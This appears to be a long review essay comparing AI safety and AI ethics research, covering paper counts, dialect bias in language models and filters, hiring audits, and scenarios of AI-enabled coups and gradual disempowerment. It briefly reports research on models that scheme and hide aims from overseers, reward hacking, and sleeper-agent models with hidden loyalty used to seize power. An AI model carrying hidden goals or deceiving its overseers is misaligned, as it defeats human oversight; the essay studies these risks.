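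The abstracts of 246 safety papers (11.3%) mention harm to people or social groups, compared with those of 3,286 ethics papers (77.8%). The classification instructions make this gap look wider than it is. The model did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a safety abstract that warned only of human extinction would not qualify, while papers were classified as ethics because they dealt with harms to people. A safety paper that discussed victims only in its main text would not count either. The share of safety papers varied by topic, from 2% for interpretability to 46% for auditing, so the low average partly reflects how much of the field studies the internal workings of models.

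Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Six mention it only as an attribute in a dataset, and none of the eight mentions Black communities. This is partly because the sorting rules classified most papers on racial bias as ethics papers. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. But one of them, the number of safety papers that mention race, depends on the labels, which determine which papers count as safety papers.

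The wording of the papers is better evidence. Across both classes, 254 papers focus on race, and only 3 describe racial harm in terms of safety. Some researchers found that safety tools, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, and even they presented their findings as ethics. A narrow definition of safety is a poor reason to leave out those harms, because safety tools cause them.

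### Few papers on catastrophe

Safety researchers also published little about the dangers raised in the open letters of 2023. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers, and 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities. Two were about control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it works against its overseers, and one was about biological risk. These 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety papers they counted.

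This complicates the usual criticism that the field neglects discrimination because it is preoccupied with extinction. Most of the published work is engineering on present models, and much of it could serve several purposes. For example, an interpretability method might one day expose a deceptive model or help a developer fix ordinary mistakes. Another 113 papers are on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. This problem matters for loss of control, but the 28 do not include these papers.

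The count also left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Tests for dangerous capabilities suit those tracks, and developers have reasons not to publish some of their results. The count of 28 papers therefore shows that little of this work reached the main conference programmes, but it is not an estimate of how much exists.

Technical research on existential risk from AI was scarce even before the open letters. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda about extinction, begins by noting that its authors knew of no technical agenda that discussed this risk at length.

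### A broader search

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and added others by following citations from 11 influential works. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383 after reading.

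Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerns noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data. Other groups cover attacks on models, data that change over time, and unsafe exploration, in which a system does damage while it learns by trial and error. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contains the few papers on superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete techniques. She and Gyevnar conclude that safety is a broad field that continues older engineering work on aircraft and nuclear power.

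Their review is good evidence that AI safety research is not only about preventing doomsday, but the breadth they found is mostly in engineering. Some papers deal with privacy or accountability, yet none of the eight types is discrimination or the concentration of power. The search terms partly explain this, since a paper on fair lending that never used "safe", "robust" or "align" would not have appeared.

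The two counts disagree about the size and variety of the field because they define safety differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count a method for training a classifier on mislabelled photographs as safety research, while Silva and Oduro count it as reliability research. A comparison with Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which also used a broad definition, shows how much this matters. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, only 27.3% met Silva and Oduro's narrow definition. Another 31.0% fell under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and most of the rest under ethics. The two studies agreed on 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics.

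Researchers therefore agree much more about what ethics is than about what safety is. But counting reliability research as safety would add little research on fairness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which counts all work to reduce harm from AI as safety, would include fairness research, but only by relabelling existing ethics papers.

### Whether ethics research lost ground

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period and stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total. Silva and Oduro emphasise that safety overtook ethics in 2025, but safety does not seem to have displaced ethics research, which nearly quadrupled while the conferences nearly tripled in size.

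The evidence from the seven technical conferences is less clear. Ethics "fell to 4.2%" of their papers in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%. But the counts imply that ethics had only about 3% in 2020, so its share must have risen to a peak and then declined. If the decline began when safety research started growing quickly, it would fit the displacement claim, but rapid growth in other papers on language models could have had the same effect. The conferences also had no fixed number of places. They accepted about 12,900 more papers in 2025 than in 2020, and safety papers made up less than a tenth of the increase.

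The evidence for displacement is stronger inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading AI companies with six American universities, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. This fits the cuts to "trust and safety" teams that Lazar and Nelson described in *AI safety on whose terms?* A company also has to divide its staff between such tasks, while a growing conference can accept more papers on both. However, a company could study bias in its products and keep the results private, which is one reason Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to data on systems in use.

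### What ethics research covers

Ethics researchers have often studied biased decisions, but they have seldom focused on what the rejected applicant would need afterward. Fairness makes up 42.1% of the ethics papers and privacy another 23.1%. Only 101 papers in six years are mainly about those later needs, with 70 on contesting a decision or obtaining recourse and 31 on explanations for the people affected.

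Power and work also receive little attention. Silva and Oduro count 94 ethics papers on participatory design, 58 on labour and the people who prepare data, and 25 on AI in the public sector. At two of the largest machine learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy. Even race receives limited attention in the ethics papers. Of the 4,226 papers, 77 name Black or African-diaspora communities, though the researchers consider this a minimum. Fairness has its own research community, but democratic accountability and the distribution of gains are marginal in both fields at these conferences. Lawyers, economists and political scientists also study those subjects, but they often publish in journals, which the count did not include.

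### Two communities that seldom work together

AI safety and AI ethics have different histories. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both worried about superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whom Silva and Oduro cite, describe an AI safety community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping sources of funding. AI ethics drew on social theory, applied ethics and studies of systems in use, such as face analysis software that made more errors on some groups than on others.

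Ethics researchers call the safety field a distraction, as they did in the dispute over the open letters. Safety researchers complain that engineers can't work out what to build from a call for "justice".

To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and drew a link between any two people who had written a paper together. They then calculated homophily, the share of links that join people in the same camp. Suppose three safety researchers have all written with one another, three ethics researchers have done the same, and one of the safety researchers has written a paper with one of the ethics researchers. There are three links within each camp and one between them, so homophily is six out of seven, or 86%. If camp made no difference, it would be about 40%, because six of the fifteen possible pairs belong to the same camp.

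In the real network, homophily was 83.1%, well above what chance would produce. But 51% of the authors in it were "mixed", meaning that their papers matched keywords from both fields. If a seventh person in the example worked on both subjects and had written with all six others, counting her links as links between groups would lower homophily from 86% to 46%. The percentages that Roytburg and Miller report for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if the calculation leaves out links to mixed authors, so the 83.1% describes collaboration among the other 49%. Some mixed authors may just have used a word from the other field's list, so the true separation is hard to determine.

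Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two fields. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their abstract attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but the calculation concerns authors.) They take this as a sign that the exchange between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people who write with many others, whatever their field.

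The lengths of the chains are better evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But ethics researchers were even less connected to one another, with only 15.0% of pairs linked within five steps.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers, including preprints from safety laboratories, on how far each discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Both scores were low in 95.4% of papers. Three-quarters of ethics papers never referred to safety, and 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics.

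The researchers call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, but their evidence doesn't show that, since a paper on how a robot learns to walk may have no reason to discuss ethics research. They also took all their ethics papers from two specialist conferences, although about two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared at technical conferences, where the fields might mix more.

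Only 59 papers, 38 from safety and 21 from ethics, both discussed the other field seriously and joined its concerns to their own. Many were about whose values a system should learn, and none were about making models robust against attack. Public oversight, including who audits developers and who can enforce the result, came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers and 1 of the 21 ethics papers. It came up more often in ethics papers that rejected the safety field's framing, appearing in 7 of 26.

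## Language models that judge people by their dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, its speakers use "be" for something that happens regularly. Listeners are often prejudiced against people who speak it. In American housing studies, callers who sounded Black got fewer appointments from landlords in mostly white areas. Language models learn from text written by people with such prejudices, so a model might treat someone worse because of how she writes, even if nobody mentions her race.

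Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested twelve language models for this prejudice in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024). The newest was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. They matter here because they concern a method that developers use to make models safe.

### The same sentence in two dialects

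The test adapts a 1960s experiment in which people listened to recordings in two languages or dialects and rated the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race and the two versions meant the same, so any difference in those likelihoods came from the dialect.

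For each word, the researchers divided its probability after the dialect version by its probability after the standard version, took the logarithm, and averaged the results over all the pairs to get a score. For example, if a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.2% after the standard version, the ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. A positive score means the model links the word more strongly to the dialect, and a negative score means the reverse. Real applicants do not write matching sentences, so the researchers also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

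The researchers compared the adjectives with a series of surveys, the first from 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the 1933 answers about Black people, and less favourable than those in any of the surveys. When the prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, the same models produced much more favourable adjectives. A general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the results, because texts in Appalachian English and texts with errors did not produce the same pattern.

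The models were also slightly less likely to link a dialect speaker with a job. The average score over 84 occupations was −0.046, which corresponds to a probability about 4.5% lower. The link tended to be weaker for more prestigious occupations. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links to the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. The strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige between occupations.

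In an imaginary trial, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime, with one tweet as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In a second trial, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models chose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of Standard American English. Real courts consider other evidence, which the experiment excluded to isolate the effect of dialect, so the figures show the direction of the bias but not how large it would be in a real trial.

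### What human feedback corrected

Developers train models on human feedback to make their answers more helpful and less harmful. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that would score well. To test how this affects racial bias, Hofmann and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3, trained without human feedback, and GPT-3.5, trained with it. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). When the prompts named Black people, the average was 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated race, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

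Human feedback therefore widened the gap between open and hidden prejudice by reducing open prejudice. In their discussion, Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained on human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice. Their test does not support this, because the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant. They had better evidence on model size, since larger models processed the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

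Hofmann and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that people can only correct what they recognise. If someone asks a model what Black people are like and it answers with an insult, any rater can mark the answer down. But if the model reads a tweet in dialect and suggests that its writer become a cook, the answer looks acceptable on its own. To see the bias, the rater would have to know that the model suggested "professor" when the same tweet was in Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues also say that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. They did not test their explanation by training a model on such examples, but later work supports parts of it.

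*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a model before and after alignment training on a task that asked it to match negative concepts with the word "black" or "white". An unbiased model would choose "black" about half the time. The model chose it 64.1% of the time before training and 91.4% afterwards, although training had reduced openly racist answers. When the prompts included names that made race obvious, the share of biased answers fell to 38.5%. The paper suggests that the trained model read an ambiguous "black" as a colour and so did not apply anything it had learned about race.

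Feedback training may also add its own bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which predict human ratings. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4% lower on average for texts in African American English, and they often scored these texts below equivalent ones in mainstream English. A developer who relies on such a reward model would be training a language model to avoid the dialect.

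### Dialect bias in newer models

The prejudice persists in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. He wrote 15 short self-introductions in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. They were also less likely to call those texts professional, by 77.4 points.

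Fifteen texts are a small sample, and Törnberg added the dialect's features systematically, so his texts may contain more of them than most people would use in an introduction. This probably increased the gaps, since Hofmann and colleagues had found stronger stereotypes in texts with more dialect features. Hofmann and colleagues also measured probabilities, while Törnberg measured answers, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether the prejudice has shrunk since 2023.

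Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and had three models rate each tweet for 12 traits. All three rated the standard versions as more articulate, with moderate effect sizes. The researchers then showed the models both versions of a tweet at once, which is closer to how an employer ranks candidates. The average effect grew by about half for DeepSeek-V3. The gaps mostly grew for the other two models as well, but additional versions of one of them, Llama, did not consistently show the increase.

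Naming the dialect in the prompt did not help, and in side-by-side comparisons it widened the gaps for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who had found kinder answers when race was explicit. But the earlier prompts named Black people, while the new ones named a way of writing. A model could have learned not to insult Black people and still rate "African American Vernacular English" as bad style.

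The group also tried to remove the bias by supplying the missing examples, training a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. The gap shrank for about half of the traits but grew for several others.

The most cautious result concerns housing. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) asked ten models to judge tenants, neighbours and roommates from 260 sentences in four varieties of English. The models were about 20% less likely to describe a prospective tenant with a positive word when the sentence was in African American English. As a baseline, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial differences, such as liking red or liking blue. These also changed the scores, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger. Opposites such as "dirty" and "clean" also both became more likely, which suggests that some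 of the effect comes from unfamiliar text disturbing the models' output in general rather than from a stereotype.

A clearer pattern appeared in two Nigerian varieties. In the tenant test, the models associated Nigerian Pidgin with the words "corrupt" and "lazy", while Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety, did slightly better than American English. Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties share a nationality, so the models' responses seem to depend on a variety's prestige as well as on its speakers' identity.

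### When the résumé changes only the name

Audits of hiring tools give a different picture, because most of them vary the applicant's name and leave the rest of the résumé in Standard English. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of identical candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. They used 24,024 pairs and about 6,000 real American job postings, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview. Törnberg ran a similar comparison with names in short biographies. The table sets their results beside his result for dialect:

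| Sign of race | Models | Gap for Black applicants, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Name, with interview decision | GPT-3.5 (2023) | −2.12 |
| Name, with interview decision | 9 later models | +0.37 to +3.01 |
| Name, with interview decision | 4 later models | no clear gap |
| Name, with "hireable" rating | 19 models (2026) | +3.1 on average |
| Dialect, with "hireable" rating | 19 models (2026) | −30.5 on average |

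The old bias based on names has disappeared or reversed. The reversal is also unfair, because an applicant with a white name can now lose an interview because of that name. Gao and colleagues think that successive rounds of alignment training first overcorrected the bias and then moved models closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after such training.

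Törnberg suggests why models treat names and dialect differently. An auditor can easily notice that "Lakisha" scores lower than "Emily" on the same résumé, so developers have a strong reason to correct that bias, but fewer people check for dialect. On this account, developers corrected the racial bias that the best-known test detects and left a related bias in place, much as human feedback did when it corrected open racism.

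Averaging scores across names can also hide lower scores for one group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. If an auditor combined the two groups, the differences could cancel. Most audits of gender find that models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews one such audit, which covered 22 models and 70 professions, but also notes a contrary result and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on the wording of the task.

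The dialect results matter for hiring software that reads less formal writing than résumés, which most people write in Standard English. Hofmann and colleagues mention applicants' social-media posts, which some employers already analyse automatically. Answers typed into a chat interview could pose the same problem.

### Thirty per cent against twenty-one

American enforcement agencies use the four-fifths rule to look for this kind of harm. They divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and treat a result below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it.

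Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply for jobs through the same screening tool. It selects 300 of the white applicants, or 30%, and 210 of the Black applicants, or 21%. The ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The tool would have had to select at least 240 Black applicants to reach it. This harm is visible only in the totals. A safety tester who read the 790 rejections of Black applicants one by one might find nothing wrong, because each could be polite, free of slurs and plausible for that applicant.

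The rule is a rough guide. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points would pass if the model invited 30% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.93, but would narrowly fail if it invited only 10%. Törnberg's dialect gap would fail whatever share of Standard English writers the models called hireable. Even if that share were 100%, the share for dialect writers would be only 69.5%, a ratio just under 0.70. His models were rating short texts, not choosing employees, so the ratio indicates the size of the gap but does not establish that any employer broke the law.

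Unlike a test of answers, a count of selections can reveal bias whether it comes from a name, a dialect or a postcode, because the auditor needs to know only who applied and who was selected. Deepak P's rejected applicant could not have shown from her own case that the system disadvantaged women, but an auditor with the employer's records might have.

### Filters that mistake dialect for abuse

Safety filters can disadvantage speakers of a dialect. Developers use these filters to keep abuse out of training data, and platforms use them to remove it from public discussion. But a filter that reacts to particular words or grammar can mistake friendly talk in a dialect for an insult. Researchers documented this problem in toxicity filters before chatbots became popular, and Törnberg later found that 18 of the 19 models he tested were more likely to call a message toxic when it was in African American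 English.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, and that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A filter meant to protect people from abuse can therefore leave a model with less ordinary writing by speakers of the dialect to learn from.

Image generators have the same problem. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested their safety systems with prompts in five non-standard dialects of English. One text filter gave harmless prompts a toxicity score 0.62 higher when they were written in African American English. OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite error and missed harmful requests in dialect. Dialect had little effect on the part of the system that draws the pictures, so the unequal treatment came from the safety filters.

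These opposite errors are hard to fix together. If a platform makes its filter less sensitive so that it stops removing harmless posts in a dialect, the filter will also miss more of the abuse that speakers of the dialect receive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that both errors come from judging words instead of what the writer is doing with them. It tested five moderation systems in eleven languages and found one system that made both errors in the same language. That is limited evidence for a common cause, but it is enough to show that changing a filter's sensitivity will not always help.

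Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, are even harder for moderation models to judge. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the models agreed with human judgements of these words little more than chance would predict, and often less. They did worst on the n-word. Results also differed widely between systems, so whether a post stays up can depend on which product the platform bought.

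### Published tests and equality law

Developers already test for bias and publish the results in system cards, the documents they release alongside new models. Those tests can catch serious faults, but a test that names a racial group measures the open prejudice that training has already reduced. Hofmann and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers commonly tested for open racism but not for the hidden kind. Two years later, Abdullah and Orji knew of no deployment guidelines that required a test for dialect bias. A developer could easily add one, since the 2,019 pairs of tweets are public. However, Törnberg's results on names suggest that a model could pass one such test and still have a related bias.

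Another reply is that equality law applies whether or not anyone calls the problem safety. Gao and colleagues describe a June 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims to proceed against Workday, which makes hiring software. The plaintiffs allege that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The court has not decided whether they did. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and will require assessments and continued monitoring.

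This is the strongest answer to the critics, because the law covers outcomes and gives some victims a way to obtain evidence. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) shows that researchers can apply measures based on adverse impact to language models and commercial hiring software. But hiring law doesn't protect someone whose harmless post is removed by a filter. Even in hiring, someone has to record applicants' race, compare outcomes by race and be willing to act on the results.

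The case supports the claim that safety work is incomplete. Alignment training, a central technique of AI safety, improved what models wrote about Black people, but the models still did not treat speakers of African American English equally. A developer who defined safety broadly could include dialect in its tests, but race hardly appears in the safety papers that *Whose Safety?* counted.

None of these experiments compares what developers spent on different problems, so they provide no evidence about displacement. They do show how false reassurance could arise. A buyer who saw a model speak well of Black people, or choose fairly between Lakisha and Emily, might reasonably conclude that it had no racial bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites earlier research finding that makers of hiring tools often could not support their claims to have reduced bias.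 But those claims were about fairness, not safety, and none of these studies examined whether they led employers to check the tools less carefully.

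## AI that obeys its owners while most people lose power

The developers of the models that marked down African American English presumably did not want that result. But an AI system can also harm people while doing exactly what its owner wants. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a paper on the economics of alignment, distinguishes between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society and take account of everyone it affects.

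They illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a tool to screen résumés and removes race from the data to avoid racial bias. The tool infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and still makes biased choices. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the tool doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarising them politically, and changes nothing. The model does what he wanted, so this is a failure of social alignment.

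Better engineering might solve the problem for Deepak P's rejected applicant if the employer wanted to hire fairly. If he didn't care about fairness, it would give him a tool that carries out his wishes more faithfully, and she would need a law to protect her.

### When others lose more than the operator gains

Suppose an action benefits a system's operator by 10 units and harms everyone else by a total of 15. A directly aligned system takes the action because its operator benefits, while a socially aligned system that adds up everyone's gains and losses does not, because the total is −5.

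More generally, let *a* be the operator's gain and *b* the combined effect on everyone else. A directly aligned system will do net harm whenever *a* > 0 and *a* + *b* < 0. Solving direct alignment only makes the system pursue *a* more reliably, so it does not prevent this harm. It can even increase it, because a capable and obedient system is more likely than a clumsy one to find and carry out actions that profit the operator at everyone else's expense.

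The conflict would disappear if the operator cared about other people as much as about himself. Korinek and Balwit consider this possibility, but warn that an altruist who misjudged what society wanted, or didn't notice when that changed, would in effect be a dictator unless a democratic process could correct him.

Governments can also change what the operator gains. If the law makes him pay the 15 that his action costs others, his gain falls from 10 to −5, and a directly aligned system does not take the action. Economists call uncompensated effects on others externalities, and Korinek and Balwit recommend the usual remedies, including taxes, bans and rights to sue. They also propose impact assessments like those for new highways. They do not want to eliminate every externality. For example, most societies accept that a company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals.

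Adding up gains and losses ignores who receives them. If an action gains a billionaire 20 and costs a poor family 15, the total is +5 and the action passes. Korinek and Balwit also describe a rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that is based on an action's effect on the worst-off person and could rule this one out. People disagree about which rule is right, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining individual preferences, short of letting one person dictate, yields a consistent ranking of all options. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for the weaker standard that a system must not contradict choices on which society broadly agrees.

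All these remedies need a government that has both the power and a reason to impose rules on AI's owners. Two scenarios published in 2025 describe how AI might leave people without such a government, one through a sudden seizure of power and the other through years of ordinary business decisions.

### A coup that needs few followers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), argues that even dictators have so far needed soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce, any of whom can refuse. The paper considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and describes three ways they could remove this limit on rulers' power.

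In one scenario, a leader seizes power by replacing people with AI that obeys only him. This would be most dangerous in the armed forces. Generals would probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition with other countries could rush them into using the weapons, and a powerful head of state could insist that the weapons put his orders above the law. After the coup, strikes would put little pressure on him because AI could do the strikers' work. He could also replace his own supporters with AI, so his regime might be far more stable than an ordinary dictatorship.

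The second way is through secret loyalty. The head of an AI company who has already replaced his researchers with loyal AI could order it to build the next generation of systems with a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, and eventually the army would buy one of these systems. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so the basic technique exists. Nobody has shown that it would survive an army's testing.

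The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have the most capable systems before anybody else. They could then design weapons without employees who might alert the public, or hack the army's existing drones. They might not need to defeat the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Whether the AI in these stories is aligned depends on whose goals we mean. A secretly loyal drone is aligned with the executive who arranged its loyalty and misaligned with the army that operates it. Safety researchers could expose that loyalty by auditing the drone for hidden goals, and strong security could stop insiders from tampering with its training. But if a drone openly obeys a president who orders it to surround the legislature, there is no hidden goal for an audit to find. Preventing this kind of abuse requires either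 people who can still overrule the president or a drone trained to refuse such orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that the danger depends heavily on circumstances and is greatest if one project gets far ahead of its competitors or if armies deploy fully autonomous systems. Someone who expects neither has less reason to worry. But they argue that only a few organisations build the most capable models, and that once AI surpasses people at AI research, the leading project could pull further ahead.

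Another objection is that a leader who wants to seize power could first dismantle the safeguards. The three researchers accept this, but they think that some safeguards, such as outside oversight, are beyond any one person's power to remove, and that a leader who sees no clear opportunity may never try. Fear of a coup could also make things worse, because a government that expected its rivals to seize power might put its own allies in charge of AI laboratories or speed up its own project. Since only one small group can win such a contest, almost everyone would do better under rules that bind everyone. But governments do not always reason this way. During the Cold War, for example, both superpowers supported friendly dictators.

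Some people worried about AI takeover object that preventing it should take priority over preventing a human coup. Suppose that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, and that a coup would install a dictator who destroys a tenth of it but would also end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. A coup would then lose 10% of the future's value for certain, while the expected loss without one would equal the probability of an AI takeover. Under these assumptions, anyone who puts that probability above 10% should prefer the coup.

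The calculation depends on the assumption that a coup makes an AI takeover less likely, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A leader whose plans most people oppose cannot rely on people to supervise his AI, so he has to trust it with weapons. A misaligned system could keep him as a figurehead until it no longer needed him, and the race with other countries might continue in the meantime. Many safeguards, such as audits, also reduce both risks. But the calculation shows how easily an argument about catastrophe can leave out democratic accountability, because it measures how much of the future's value survives and gives no separate weight to whether people have any say in that future.

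### A society that stops needing its people

In the second scenario, most people lose power without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state have served human interests partly because they needed human participation to run. If AI gradually replaces that participation, people lose influence over all three.

The process is easiest to see in the economy, where companies depend on people as workers and customers. As AI becomes cheaper and better at more tasks, companies that replace their staff can undercut those that don't, so even reluctant employers follow. Wages fall, people have less to spend, and businesses turn to the customers who still have money, including other highly automated businesses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this sequence to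 the point where people cannot afford basic needs. It classifies the risk as unintentional, with many systems contributing and no single defining event. It therefore places much of the risk management in how society integrates AI and provides for people, rather than in the AI model.

Culture changes in a similar way. People have always created the stories, arguments and beliefs that spread through a society and chosen which to pass on. If AI systems write more of what people read and also decide who sees it, the ideas that spread may be those that suit the systems' operators or hold attention, whether or not they are good for the people who adopt them.

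Governments have a practical reason to listen to citizens because they have needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Some governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect. A government that taxed a few AI companies and used AI for administration and policing could hold elections and still have little to fear from voters.

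These changes reinforce one another. People with less economic power find it harder to get laws that protect their income, while rich companies can pay for lobbying and persuasion. Every AI system involved may be directly aligned. When an employer replaces a worker with AI, the employer keeps the savings, while the loss of bargaining power is spread across everyone who works for a living. Korinek and Balwit's condition can therefore hold for thousands of decisions that each look harmless.

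Kulveit and colleagues write in their conclusion that people could lose influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". They think preventing this would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation, major changes in society and more research.

### Whether people could take back control

Several publications from 2026 question or refine parts of this account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes depending on AI from losing power to it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. Surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

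A country that let AI run its tax office would not meet this demanding test if parliament could vote to bring back human officials. But if nobody remembered how to collect taxes without AI, the vote would change little, and parliament would have lost its influence despite keeping its formal authority.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that the score doesn't show how that influence is distributed among people. This is a serious limitation because a world in which one person commands every AI system might score high, even though everyone else would have lost power in the way *AI-Enabled Coups* describes.

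*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, along with similar accounts such as Kasirzadeh's, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could replace most workers, the economic part of the scenario would stop too. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that their scenario needs no dramatic breakthrough, but it still assumes continued progress through a long series of small improvements.

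A more political objection is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents so that courts can assign liability. It considers whether this would speed up disempowerment, and argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax AI and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on workers, because AI may not want leisure, and so may not work less when taxed.

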